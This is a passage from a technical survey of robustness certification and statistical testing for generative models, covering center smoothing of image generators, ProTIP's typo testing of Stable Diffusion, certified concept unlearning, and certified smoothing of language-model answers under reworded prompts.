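A rectangle consists of only four numbers, and slight noise in a photograph barely moves it. Noise can move the output of a generator with many latent variables much further, even if the generator is well behaved. Suppose a generator simply returns its 128 latent numbers, and d is Euclidean distance. Changing the input by ε then changes the output by exactly ε, but noise with standard deviation σ moves the output by about 11.3σ, because the 128 small random changes add up. For ε = σ, the exact method needs a radius of about 12σ and certifies a distance of about 24σ, which is about 24 times the true change. In the practical version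 with 30 candidates, the returned output is itself noisy, so R̂ is about 16σ and the certified distance is about 48σ.

The problem grows with the number of latent variables. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 of them, so noise of σ in each has a total length of 128σ. If its images responded equally to all of these variables, the exact method would certify a distance more than 250 times the true change. A real generator's output may be insensitive to many directions in its latent space, which would reduce the ratio.

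### What the guarantee covers

The certificate limits how far apart two outputs of the smoothed generator can be. It doesn't limit how far BigGAN's own output can move, so a user who runs the original model has no guarantee. *Position* (2025) makes the same distinction for classifiers, where the proof certifies the smoothed classifier. The distance between the smoothed and original images is known only from measurements on the 50 test vectors.

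The program returns one of its samples, so the result is a real BigGAN picture without the blur of an average. But it comes from a latent vector that differs from the requested one. At σ = 0.05, the two vectors are about 0.57 apart, more than ten times the largest certified radius. Running the program twice on the same input can therefore produce two different pictures. For the generator that returns its latent numbers, two runs would give outputs about 14σ apart, whereas without smoothing the outputs would be identical. Smoothing can make a well-behaved generator less consistent, and is most useful where the original has sudden jumps.

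Drawing new samples for each run also affects what the confidence level means. Kumar and Goldstein set it at 99 percent, and half of the permitted 1 percent error is for the chance that the program chooses a bad output. The proof assumes that the run at x' has succeeded, although the theorem is worded as though it covered all changed inputs at once. Each new run has its own chance of failing, so an attacker who tries 1,000 changed inputs has 1,000 chances to get a failed run. The program could reuse the same noise every time, but then the attacker could search for an input on which that noise is unrepresentative.

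Smoothing a large model requires a lot of computation. With the BigGAN settings, the program generates about 30 candidates, 2,000 images to choose among them and 2,000 more to check the choice. That makes about 4,030 images for each one it returns, and a certificate requires another 10,000. At one second per image, returning an image would take about 67 minutes, or almost four hours with a certificate.

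A conformity property would avoid some of these problems. Suppose a scoring model classifies each picture as showing a dog or not. The answer is yes or no, so the original bound applies directly, without LPIPS or a factor of 10. If 99 percent of the noisy outputs at x are classified as showing a dog, at least 90 percent are at any input within σ of x. The result would depend on the scoring model's classifications, but its meaning would be clear to a reader.

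### Other kinds of noise and outputs with several clusters

Later research has done more to extend center smoothing than to tighten its bounds. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) explains how to use other kinds of noise by replacing the Gaussian bound with the bound for the new noise. One suggested combination would certify an image reconstruction model against an attacker who can arbitrarily alter a single patch of the input.

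*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) avoids the overlapping balls by certifying an encoder's embeddings. It guarantees that the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an original and an altered input is at least

2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1,

where S is a score for how stable the embeddings are under noise. If S is 0.95 and ε is half of σ, the cosine is at least 0.75. An engineer could in principle treat a generator and an encoder together as one long encoder. However, the smoothed output would then be an embedding, with no picture attached to it.

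Models that use a seed pose a further problem because one input can have several correct outputs. In *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026) give the example of an oncoming car that may turn left or wait. Averaging the two predictions gives a car that does neither. Their method groups the noisy predictions into clusters, trims outliers, averages within each cluster, and picks a cluster with probability proportional to its size. It also draws a box around most of each cluster and gives a proven lower bound, which holds for every input within a given radius, on the probability that the smoothed prediction falls in one of the boxes.

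They tested this on driving data and on a simulated quadrotor with two safe routes around some obstacles. In one simulation, the original controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights. Trimmed averaging over all predictions raised this to 41, because the average of the two routes led into the obstacles. The clustered version reduced the number of crashes to 10.

None of the experiments involved images, which would first require choosing a clustering method. The bound can also loosen as the number of clusters grows. A more basic problem is that the proof requires the same clusters for every input in the neighbourhood, but the practical method builds them around the input it receives. A system given only the altered input cannot determine which clusters the original would have produced.

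### Medical scans and face restoration

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners can work faster by taking fewer measurements and having a network reconstruct the full picture. Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)*, found that smoothing such a network as a whole was ineffective. The network they studied alternates between removing noise from the picture and making it agree with the measurements. SMUG instead smooths every noise-removal step, by averaging over noisy copies.

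Liang and colleagues prove that a change in the measurements alters the picture by at most a constant C times the size of that change. With enough noise, C is at most 1. If the pictures can have a Euclidean size of up to 10, this requires noise with a standard deviation above 8 on each pixel, although a pixel's value is usually below 1. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the level they report for smoothing the whole network, the formula puts C above 10²³ after eight steps. The proof also assumes an exact average, but a program can only average a limited number of samples.

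The evidence that SMUG works therefore comes from testing it against attacks. Because plain averaging can blur structural details, Liang and colleagues introduced a version that learns how much weight to give each noisy copy. On knee scans under a moderate attack, this version had a PSNR more than 1 decibel higher than both adversarial training and a diffusion model. It took about 25 seconds per scan, compared with nearly five minutes for the diffusion model.

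Other researchers limit the sensitivity of the network itself, which avoids running it thousands of times. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (2026) presents denoisers that provably shrink the distance between any two inputs. These denoisers still produce somewhat worse pictures than the best unconstrained ones, although the gap has narrowed.

*Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration* (Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to generators that restore damaged photographs of faces. In flow matching, a network specifies a velocity for every possible picture, and the generator follows these velocities from a noisy start to a finished image. If the velocities at two pictures never differ by more than ρ times the distance between the pictures, the gap between two paths grows at a rate of at most ρ times its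 current size. If the process starts from the damaged photograph plus noise and runs for one unit of time, two photographs ε apart give results at most e^ρ·ε apart, provided both runs use the same noise. This bound is about 2.7ε for ρ = 1 and 148ε for ρ = 5.

The LipsFlower model uses approximate limits on its layers and a training penalty at sampled points. These encourage a low ρ but do not guarantee it, so the formula does not certify the trained model. Under attack, the faces LipsFlower restored changed less than those restored by the same type of model without these controls.

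Stability may also conflict with realism. Many sharp faces could produce the same blurred one, and a deterministic model that reproduces this variety must switch between different faces when the blurred input changes slightly. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) found that, among models that enlarge small pictures, those whose results more closely matched the statistics of real image pairs were less robust to attack on average. Requiring a certificate with a small δ could therefore exclude the most realistic deterministic models.

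### Diffusion models

Much of the work that combines smoothing with diffusion models certifies labels. Some researchers use a diffusion model to clean up noisy copies of an input before passing them to a classifier, and *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses the diffusion model as the classifier. *Cert-LAS* smooths text-to-image models by adding noise to their parameters, but it certifies only a watermark.

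No published work appears to have used center smoothing to certify the images produced by a text-to-image diffusion model. A certificate for the model's starting noise would cover only small Euclidean changes to that noise, so it would not cover typing errors in the prompt.

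## Testing Stable Diffusion against typing errors

A tester who cannot try every typing error can sample some at random, generate pictures for each, and use the results to infer how the model handles the rest. Zhang and colleagues built ProTIP to do this for Stable Diffusion. Like randomized smoothing, ProTIP only needs to run the model.

### What a random sample can guarantee

Suppose a tester draws 59 typos of one prompt independently at random, and all 59 are harmless, meaning they still give acceptable pictures. If only 95 percent of typos were harmless, the chance of drawing 59 harmless ones in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 percent. A lower share would make this result even less likely. The tester can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that at least 95 percent of typos are harmless. This holds no matter how many possible typos the prompt has.

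The 59 passes don't rule out a typo that produces a disastrous picture. If only one of a prompt's 1,000 one-letter variants does so, a random sample of 59 will miss it about 94 percent of the time. The guarantee also applies only to typos drawn in the same way as the sample. A tester who picks wrong letters evenly from the alphabet learns little about how the model handles typos from people who mostly hit neighbouring keys.

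When some typos fail, the tester can use Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent trials, with n fixed in advance, the observed share of passes differs from the true share by at most

ε = √(ln(2/σ) / 2n)

with probability at least 1 − σ. With 100 trials and σ = 0.05, ε is 0.136, so 95 passes would prove a true share of at least 81 percent. The inequality works for any true share, which makes it wasteful when nearly everything passes. After 59 passes in 59 trials it guarantees only 82 percent, compared with 95 percent from the direct calculation.

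Fixing n in advance is awkward when every trial requires dozens of pictures. A tester would prefer to check the result after each typo and stop once it is good enough, but Hoeffding's inequality applies only when n doesn't depend on the results. Each check is another chance to mistake a lucky run for proof, so the total risk of a wrong conclusion can exceed σ.

### The share of harmless typos

ProTIP measures probabilistic robustness, the share of random changes that leave the output acceptable. For a prompt x, Zhang and colleagues define it as

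R(x) = Σ I(x') · P(x'), summed over every x' with s(T(x), T(x')) ≥ γ.

Here P(x') is the probability that the random process produces the misspelt prompt x'. I(x') is 1 if x' gives exactly the same distribution of images as x, and 0 otherwise. T is CLIP's text encoder, s is a similarity measure such as the cosine, and γ is the threshold above which two prompts count as having the same meaning. R(x) is the probability that a random typo that keeps the prompt's meaning leaves the distribution of images unchanged. The tester sets a target for R(x) and a confidence level, for example at least 0.8 with 95 percent confidence.

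ProTIP makes each typo using one of five methods: inserting, deleting or replacing a letter, swapping two letters, or hitting a nearby key. It repeats this until it has changed the chosen proportion of words. The example prompt "A white dog plays with a red ball on the green grass" has twelve words, so an error rate of 10 percent means about one misspelt word, such as "daog" for "dog".

One weakness of the meaning filter is that it uses a CLIP text encoder, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 do. A typo that any person would understand may still change the encoding so much that the prompt's similarity to the original falls below γ, and ProTIP then discards the prompt as a change of meaning. These are the typos most likely to spoil the picture, so the filter can make a model look more robust than it is. The filter can also let through real changes of meaning. One published example of a typo turns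 "a red ball" into "a rad ball", which replaces one real word with another.

### Deciding whether one typo is harmful

ProTIP generates pictures from the original prompt and from the misspelt one, and computes every picture's CLIPScore against the original prompt. The typo counts as harmful if a one-sided statistical test shows that the misspelt prompt's pictures score significantly lower on average, and as harmless otherwise.

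ProTIP performs this test in up to five stages. After any stage, it can stop and conclude that the typing errors are harmful if the score has already fallen a lot, or harmless if a significant result has become unlikely. The supplement, *Probabilistic Robustness Verification on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, gives the thresholds in standard deviations of the score.

| Pictures per prompt so far | Harmful if the average falls by more than | Harmless if it falls by less than |
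|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| 35 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 47 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| 59 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Because the number in the first row is negative, the test stops there and classifies the misspelling as harmless only if the misspelt prompt's pictures score slightly better than the originals.

Early stopping reduces the average number of pictures needed, but a close case can require more than a test of fixed size. A fixed-size test with the same error rates would need about 77 pictures for the two prompts together. The staged test can need 118, but it averages 45 when the typo has no effect and 61 when the typo lowers the average score by half a standard deviation.

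The test flags a typo that has no effect as harmful at most 5 percent of the time. It misses 30 percent of typos that lower the average by half a standard deviation, and a larger share of those that lower it by less.

### Estimating the share

The outer loop draws typos one at a time, runs the test on each and keeps a running share of harmless ones. To allow for stopping at any point, it replaces Hoeffding's margin with a wider one:

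ε(σ, n) = √((0.6 · log(log₁.₁ n + 1) + log(24/σ)/1.8) / n).

This type of bound comes from *Adaptive Concentration Inequalities for Sequential Decision Problems* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2016). It holds at every sample size at once, so the tester may check after each typo and stop whenever the results look good. Allowing these repeated checks makes the bound looser, partly through the first term under the root, which grows extremely slowly with n.

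ProTIP reports a pass as soon as the observed share minus ε reaches the target. If the sampling budget runs out first, it reports a failure, but this may only mean that the sample was too small. With 95 percent confidence, 347 harmless typos out of 400 give a range from 0.75 to 0.99 under this formula with natural logarithms, so the true share could be above or below 0.8.

### What the experiments found

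Zhang and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and SDXL-Turbo, a version that needs far fewer denoising steps. The prompts were captions from MS-COCO, a large collection of photographs. With a target of 0.8, Stable Diffusion 1.5 passed on one illustrated prompt when 10 percent of the words had errors and failed when 20 percent did.

The ProTIP paper checked its estimates against a reference value for each prompt, which approximated the true share using 1,000 typos, with pictures generated for each typo until the distribution of its CLIPScores stopped changing. Over 107 prompts, the relative gap between ProTIP's lower bound and the reference value shrank towards the theoretical margin as the number of typos grew. This shows that the sampling works, but the reference value also depends on CLIPScore, so the comparison doesn't show that people would agree about which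 typos are harmful.

For one prompt on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a 10 percent error rate, ProTIP classified 347 of 400 typos as harmless. It classified 246 of these after the first stage, using a fifth of the images that the full test needs. It classified 97 percent of the harmless typos and 68 percent of the harmful ones before the last stage.

This prompt was unusually favourable. Zhang and colleagues also give average counts over 36 random prompts for the first four stages. The table shows these counts added up and the resulting possible share of harmless typos, assuming 400 typos per prompt, as in the single case.

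| Model and error rate | Harmless, settled early | Harmful, settled early | Left for the last stage | Possible share harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 10% | 266 | 103 | 31 | 67–74% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 20% | 206 | 163 | 31 | 52–59% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 10% | 254 | 108 | 38 | 64–73% |
| SDXL-Turbo, 10% | 262 | 112 | 26 | 66–72% |

The average share is below 0.8 for all three models, even with about one misspelt word in ten. The models are also too close to rank, because the ranges for the 36 prompts almost coincide. In a preprint, Zhang and colleagues found version 1.4 less robust than version 1.5 on one prompt.

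For this prompt, the test stopped after the first stage with a verdict of harmless for 246 of the 400 typos, or 61.5 percent. This is surprising, because a typo that has no effect on the scores should get that verdict only 44 percent of the time, and some of the 400 were harmful. The misspelt prompts may have produced slightly higher scores here. Or the program may have compared all the typos with the same 12 original pictures, which happened to score low. If those pictures scored one standard error below their true average, the expected figure would rise from 44 to about 79 percent.

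Reusing the original pictures for every typo would also make the outer loop's bound unreliable, because the bound requires independent verdicts. A single unrepresentative set of originals would bias hundreds of verdicts in the same direction. A tester can avoid this by generating new originals for each typo, which roughly doubles the number of pictures.

Zhang and colleagues also used ProTIP to compare three spelling correctors, which repair the prompt before it reaches the model. Over 36 prompts, Autocorrect did best overall, ahead of Pyspellchecker and Gramformer. When a corrector restores the original prompt exactly, the typo is harmless by definition, so a tester can count such cases without generating any pictures. The ranking does not include the damage a corrector may do to correctly spelt prompts, such as changing an unusual surname into a common word.

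### A reported pass that the formula does not allow

To show the benefit of stopping early, Zhang and colleagues compare ProTIP with Hoeffding's inequality at fixed sample sizes. They report that ProTIP met its target after 78 typos, whereas the fixed-size method failed with 50 and passed with 200. The preprint and the published conference version give the same number and formula.

If "log" in the formula means the natural logarithm, a test with 78 typos cannot pass. At σ = 0.05, the margin is 0.27, so even if all 78 typos were harmless, the proved share of harmless typos would be only 0.73. The table gives the margins at this confidence level.

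| Typos tested | Hoeffding, fixed size | Adaptive, natural log | Adaptive, base-10 log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.192 | 0.337 | 0.222 |
| 78 | 0.154 | 0.271 | 0.179 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.240 | 0.158 |
| 200 | 0.096 | 0.171 | 0.113 |
| 400 | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.080 |

Accepting a lower confidence level doesn't help, because the margin calculated with natural logarithms stays above 0.22 at 78 typos for every σ below 1. The same problem affects the illustrated prompt. Zhang and colleagues say that 70 to 100 typos were enough to reach 0.8, but at 95 percent confidence even a perfect record would need at least 146.

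If "log" means base 10, the margin at 78 typos falls to 0.179, and 77 harmless ones would then be enough. The supplement partly supports this reading, because its derivatives of the formula contain a factor of 1/ln 10, which is correct only for base-10 logarithms. But it also gives Hoeffding's inequality as σ = 2e^(−2nε²) and presents this as equivalent to the version with "log", which is true only for natural logarithms.

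The mathematics requires natural logarithms. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) derives the same formula from a condition on exponentials of the random variable, which natural logarithms undo. The example settings on Zhang and colleagues' code page are also consistent with natural logarithms. They specify 800 typos, an error threshold of 0.08 and σ = 0.3, which gives only 70 percent confidence. The natural-log margin for that σ falls to 0.08 at about 780 typos.

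Base-10 logarithms would not explain the whole comparison either. At σ = 0.05, the fixed method could fail at 50 typos only if at least four of them were harmful, but ProTIP could pass at 78 only if at most one of the 78 was. These can't both be true if the two methods used the same typos in the same order, so it is unclear where the number 78 came from.

The published formula does not justify the claimed confidence, but passing the model may still have been correct. If 77 of 78 typos were harmless, a direct calculation shows that a true share of harmless typos below 0.8 would be extremely unlikely, even allowing for repeated checks.

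A tester can use tighter bounds than ProTIP's. If the sample size is fixed in advance, 14 harmless typos out of 14 are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that at least 0.8 of typos are harmless, since 0.8¹⁴ is 0.044. For a tester who wants to stop early, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives a simple method that sets a maximum number of trials T and divides the permitted error σ equally among the T possible stopping points. The margin after n trials is then √(ln(T/σ)/2n). With a maximum of 400 trials, a tester who sees only harmless typos can establish the 0.8 share after 113, compared with 146 using ProTIP's formula. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020) give another bound that holds at every sample size and improves on methods based on Hoeffding's inequality.

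### Finding no difference is not proving equality

The more serious problem is that ProTIP counts a typo as harmless when its test finds no fall in score, and a small sample can easily miss a real fall. Suppose every typo lowered the scores slightly and the test missed the fall nine times in ten. ProTIP would then count about 90 percent of typos as harmless, and with enough typos it would pass the model at a threshold of 0.8. The true share of harmless typos would be 0 under ProTIP's own definition, because every typo changed the distribution.

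Larger samples create the opposite problem. Almost any change to a prompt alters the distribution of images at least slightly, and a test with enough images will detect the difference if it affects the score. The same model can therefore appear less robust because the tester generated more images per typo. Readers need to know that number to interpret a figure such as 347 out of 400.

The test's known error rates give a lower bound on the share of typos that are not harmful. Suppose a typo counts as harmful only if it lowers the average score by at least half a standard deviation, and the test misses up to 30 percent of harmful typos. If the share of typos that pass the test is proved to be at least q, then at least (q − 0.3)/0.7 of all typos are not harmful. For q = 0.8, this bound is about 0.71. The calculation requires new original pictures for each typo and scores that behave as the test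 assumes.

An equivalence test would address the problem. The tester chooses the largest difference that would not matter, and the test assumes that the real difference is at least this large unless the pictures provide enough evidence that it is smaller. A typo tested with too few pictures would then count as unproven instead of harmless.

Proving equivalence also takes more pictures. If the largest acceptable difference is half a standard deviation, 12 pictures per prompt cannot prove equivalence at the usual 5 percent level, because the margin of error is larger than half a standard deviation. All 246 verdicts from the first stage would therefore be undecided. With 59 pictures per prompt, the observed averages would have to be within about 0.2 standard deviations of each other, and a typo with no effect would pass about 72 percent of the time. In return, at most 5 percent of typos with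 an unacceptable effect would pass, so a proved pass rate of 0.8 would show that the share of typos with an acceptable effect is at least about 0.79, instead of 0.71.

Neither version would detect a change that doesn't affect the CLIPScores. If "a dog in a garden" normally produces many breeds and a typo makes every dog a poodle, the pictures may fit the original prompt just as well as before. Like TrustGen's score, the test measures conformity, although ProTIP's definition requires output similarity. The supplement presents this as an advantage, because the score ignores variation in style and background. That suits a user who wants any picture of a dog, but not one who relies on the usual variety of breeds.

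A two-sample test on image features could detect the loss of variety. The tester passes all the pictures through a vision network and computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of embeddings, then repeatedly shuffles the pictures between the sets and recomputes the MMD. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the two sets probably came from different distributions. Zhang and colleagues avoided two-sample tests because standard ones perform poorly on data with as many dimensions as images, but embeddings have far fewer.

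*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses tests of this kind to check which language model is behind an online service. In one experiment with 10 samples per prompt, the tests detected differences more reliably as the number of prompts rose from 1 to 100. Pooling typos in the same way could reveal effects too small to detect with 59 pictures per typo, although it would not show which typos caused them. *PromptLA* (2024) addresses the related problem of verifying the integrity of a text-to-image model that the tester can only query.

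A feature test has the same limitation as ProTIP's test if the tester treats "no significant difference" as "no difference". The tester could address this by setting a maximum acceptable MMD and requiring an upper confidence limit for the MMD to stay below it. People would still have to look at pairs of picture sets to choose that maximum.

### What has followed ProTIP

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues list ProTIP as the only verifier of text-to-image robustness. They note that researchers have hardly studied two standard questions from classifier verification for text-to-image models: whether any harmful change exists within a given neighbourhood, and how large a neighbourhood can be before one appears. As of December 2026, there appears to be no second verifier for typing errors in image prompts, though later researchers have applied similar statistics to other properties.

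*Calibrate What You SHIP* (2026) controls the risk in the pictures a system releases. The system generates several candidates, checks them with a vision-language model and may release none. In one comparison, a policy that chose among 16 candidates released a picture for 49.5 percent of prompts, with a measured risk of 0.166. One version of the method has a finite-sample guarantee, but the main results use a rule that releases more pictures without that guarantee. Both versions address conformity over a range of prompts, so a released picture may still change completely when the user makes a typing error.

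The closest successor, *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026), concerns concept unlearning, which means editing a model so that it stops generating something, such as violence, an artist's style or a celebrity's face. The paper first shows why attacks alone cannot establish that the edit worked. In attacks on a version of SD-Turbo edited to remove sexual content, the success rate was 0 with 100 attempts, but with 10,000 it averaged 65 percent and was still rising.

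Their method bounds the probability that the concept reappears. It moves the embedding of a prompt about the concept a limited distance in a direction associated with that concept. One classifier checks whether the new embedding still expresses the concept, the model generates a picture, and a second classifier checks the picture. Unlike ProTIP, the method adds the measured error rates of both classifiers to the final bound. The table shows the calculation for violence in SDXL-Turbo before any unlearning.

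| Part of the bound | Value |
|---|---|
| New embeddings that no longer express the concept | 0.268 |
| Pictures in which the classifier found violence | 0.158 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 0.134 |
| Error rate of the picture classifier | 0.137 |
| Allowance for sampling error | 0.040 |
| Total | 0.737 |

The probability of violence is therefore at most 73.7 percent, with 99 percent confidence. Classifier error accounts for more than a third of this bound. The first row's contribution is also purely conservative, because the method counts every embedding that has lost the concept as if it had produced a violent picture.

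The allowance of 0.04 for sampling error is doubtful because it assumes that the 138,156 embeddings and 12,270 pictures are independent. Mansi and colleagues produced them all from 714 prompts by moving each prompt's embedding many times, and variants of one prompt are likely to behave alike. If only different prompts count as independent, the allowance rises to about 0.26 and the bound to 0.96, which excludes almost nothing. The smaller allowance is easier to defend if the guarantee covers only random variants of those 714 prompts.

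The theorem limits an average probability over random embeddings, although Mansi and colleagues describe the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood. A determined attacker can succeed more often than that average. Mansi and colleagues compared average bounds with average attack success rates in 36 combinations of model, unlearning method and type of concept, and in four of them at least one attack's success rate exceeded the bound. For unsafe content in SDXL-Turbo after one unlearning method, the best attack succeeded 36.9 percent of the time, while the bound was 32.5 percent. The attack prompts in these cases were barely coherent, and Mansi and colleagues suggest that the direction they chose did not capture these prompts.

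## Language-model answers under reworded prompts

Long answers are the hardest outputs to compare, because negation and paraphrase cause even more trouble than in single sentences. Adding "not" to "the tenant may leave early" in a 300-word summary of a rental contract reverses the most important point but changes only about a third of a percent of the text. A complete rewrite could keep every point. Programs can compare short answers by checking whether two labels or numbers are equal, so most certificates for language models cover only short answers.

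### Which parts of an answer break

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, argue that comparing whole answers can hide a change to a single name, number or conclusion. Their training method splits an answer at punctuation marks and represents each segment by the average of the model's internal activations over its words. It then matches the segments for a clean input with those for an altered one and measures how far each drifts. The training penalty adds the average drift to a smoothed version of the largest drift. If one of ten segments drifts by 0.8 and the others do not drift, the average is only 0.08, but the smoothed largest drift can remain close to 0.8.

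The paper's experiments do not show which segments break, despite its title. The paper compares segments only during training, when the model processes the same reference summary for both inputs. The comparison is therefore between two internal representations of the same words, not two answers that the model wrote.

Li and colleagues altered news and medical articles and measured the effect on whole summaries produced by fine-tuned versions of BART-base, T5-base and Mistral-7B. The table shows their results for BART-base on news articles after segment training. The middle column is 1 minus BERTScore, a similarity score based on word embeddings.

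| Change to the article | Change in overlap with a reference summary | Embedding difference between the two summaries | Share of words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and deleted words | 0.06% | 0.072 | 17% |
| Synonyms | 0.15% | 0.066 | 15% |
| Paraphrase | 0.57% | 0.447 | 89% |

Paraphrasing the article led the model to rewrite nearly the whole summary, yet the overlap with the reference barely changed. These averages don't show whether the new summary expressed the same facts in other words or included different facts that matched the reference equally well.

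Some of the paper's comparisons are also unreliable. It reports an average change in overlap of 0.12 percent, 81 percent less than with SMART, an older training method. The three figures in the table average 0.26 percent, which would make the reduction about 60 percent. The 0.12 percent figure would result if gains under two kinds of change offset the loss under the third. For Mistral-7B, the largest model, the paper reports that the segment method ties with SMART on a combined risk score, at 0.442. Applying the paper's formula to its component figures gives the segment method 0.495, the worst score of the three methods compared.

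### Changes in layout and invisible characters

The effect of a prompt change is easier to measure when the answer is a single label. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on classification and multiple-choice tasks. They made 200 variants of each prompt. Some changed only the layout, such as "Sentence [I]-" instead of "Sentence 1:". Others contained invisible characters, markup or typing errors.

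Layout changes lowered the models' accuracy by between 17 and 26 percent on average, and text changes by between 3 and 27 percent. However, Zhou and colleagues had selected tasks on which the changes lowered accuracy by more than 1 percent. For Llama 3.1, they also list the effect of layout changes on a wider set of 24 tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.9 points over the six selected tasks, but by only 6.4 points over all 24, with a median fall of about 2.6 points. It rose on eight of the 24. The largest fall was 55 points, on a task in which the model must combine two facts.

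In a smaller experiment with free text, changing the text lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model by 34.3 points on school maths problems and by 35.9 points on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. The scores count only exact matches with the expected answer, so some of the fall may come from correct answers in an unexpected form.

### Rewording a prompt and running it again

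A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so its answer can change even when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70 percent of runs and "no" in the rest. Two runs of the same prompt then disagree 42 percent of the time. If a rewording lowers the share of "yes" to 60 percent, a run of the original prompt and a run of the reworded one disagree 46 percent of the time. Nearly all of that disagreement is due to chance, as with fresh seeds in an image generator.

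Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes this randomness but can distort the comparison. In the example, the model would answer "yes" to both prompts, hiding the 10-point shift. If the shares had been 51 and 49 percent, the model's answer would have changed from "yes" to "no" even though the shift was only two points.

Zhou and colleagues avoided random variation in their label experiments by reading the model's scores for the possible first tokens directly. Li and colleagues report no comparison with repeated runs on an unaltered article. For long answers, a tester can generate several answers to each prompt and check whether answers to different prompts differ more than answers to the same prompt do.

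### Smoothing over synonyms

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts randomized smoothing to text. The program first uses a language model to rank the words of an input by importance, and keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes 1,000 variants of this shortened input, keeping a random selection of words in each and replacing the rest with synonyms. An encoder groups the variants by meaning, and the program keeps only the largest group. The output is the model's most common answer to the variants in that group.

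CluCERT's input neighbourhood consists of all texts that can be made from the shortened input by substituting at most d words. It certifies a label or, for maths problems, a single number, but not free text.

Suppose each variant leaves s of the n words unchanged. The probability that these include at least one of the d altered words is at most

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. For a 20-word input with four words left unchanged, Δ is 0.20 for one altered word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. If the selection misses every altered word, the original and altered texts should produce the same variant. An answer's share of the votes can therefore change by at most Δ. With two possible labels, a label with 95 percent of the votes would keep at least 58 percent after two changes, but might fall to 44 percent after three. Wang and colleagues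 tighten the bound by multiplying Δ by a stability factor γ between 0 and 1.

CluCERT was tested with GPT-3.5 on 2,000 examples from each of three datasets. Its average certified radius was 1.58 words for the sentiment of film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for school maths problems. RanMASK, an earlier method that replaces words with a blank marker, reached 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as another earlier method because it looks up synonyms without querying a language model. However, it still has to run the model on up to 1,000 variants to certify one input.

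The proof has a serious gap. It assumes that the variants are identical when none of the altered words survive. That would hold if a blank marker hid each replaced word, but CluCERT uses synonyms, which depend on the word they replace. If someone changes "good" to "awful", CluCERT might replace "good" with "fine" and "awful" with "terrible", and the variants would then differ. Wang and colleagues also set γ to approximately the winning answer's share of the votes, which they justify with an independence assumption. In addition, an altered word in the full text could change which words survive the shortening, and the certified neighbourhood does not cover that possibility. The reported radii are therefore estimates rather than proved bounds.

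Even a valid certificate of this kind would be undesirable for maths problems, because the neighbourhood allows any word to change. The model would have to give the same answer when "three apples" becomes "five apples". Certified filters that label prompts as harmful also guarantee only that the label stays the same.

### Correcting a systematic shift

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy loss they measured to a systematic shift inside the model. A network's average output over random changes to an input can differ from its output for the original input. For example, a ReLU unit returns 0 for an input of 0, but its average output is 0.5 if the input moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability. Such shifts can leave the correct label with a lower score than a wrong one.

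Their method estimates the shift from examples and subtracts it. The more flexible version estimates the shift as a linear function of the model's internal features, computed directly with a regression formula. This requires access to the model's weights and many runs on altered prompts. Afterwards, the correction adds almost no computation to each answer.

The certificate guarantees that at least 90 percent of random variants of a prompt give the correct label. It uses the margin, which measures how far the correct label is ahead of the best alternative. By Chebyshev's inequality, the guarantee holds if the average margin over the variants is at least √10, or about 3.2, standard deviations above zero. Suppose the original prompt has a margin of 5, and the variants lower it by 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. The average margin is then 3, which is too small for a certificate.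 Removing this shift raises the average to 5, which is enough.

The table gives averages over the selected tasks. The first three columns show relative changes in accuracy, and the last two show the share of prompts that qualified for a certificate using Chebyshev's inequality.

| Model and type of change | Accuracy lost to the changes | Share of that loss recovered | Accuracy lost on clean prompts | Certified before | Certified after |
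|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layout | 26.2% | 20.1% | 4.9% | 7.9% | 17.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, layout | 16.7% | 67.8% | 3.7% | 8.9% | 36.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B, layout | 17.9% | 93.4% | 2.9% | 9.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, text | 21.3% | 66.4% | 16.4% | 20.7% | 29.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, text | 26.9% | 51.1% | 12.8% | 8.8% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B, text | 2.8% | 55.2% | 1.1% | 32.4% | 63.8% |

The correction raised the certified share in every row but made the models less accurate on clean prompts. With the more conservative Hoeffding's inequality, the highest certified share after correction was 31 percent. Zhou and colleagues estimated the range of possible shifts from half of each prompt's variants, so the guarantee depends on that estimate. In their tests, the models labeled the remaining variants of certified prompts correctly almost every time.

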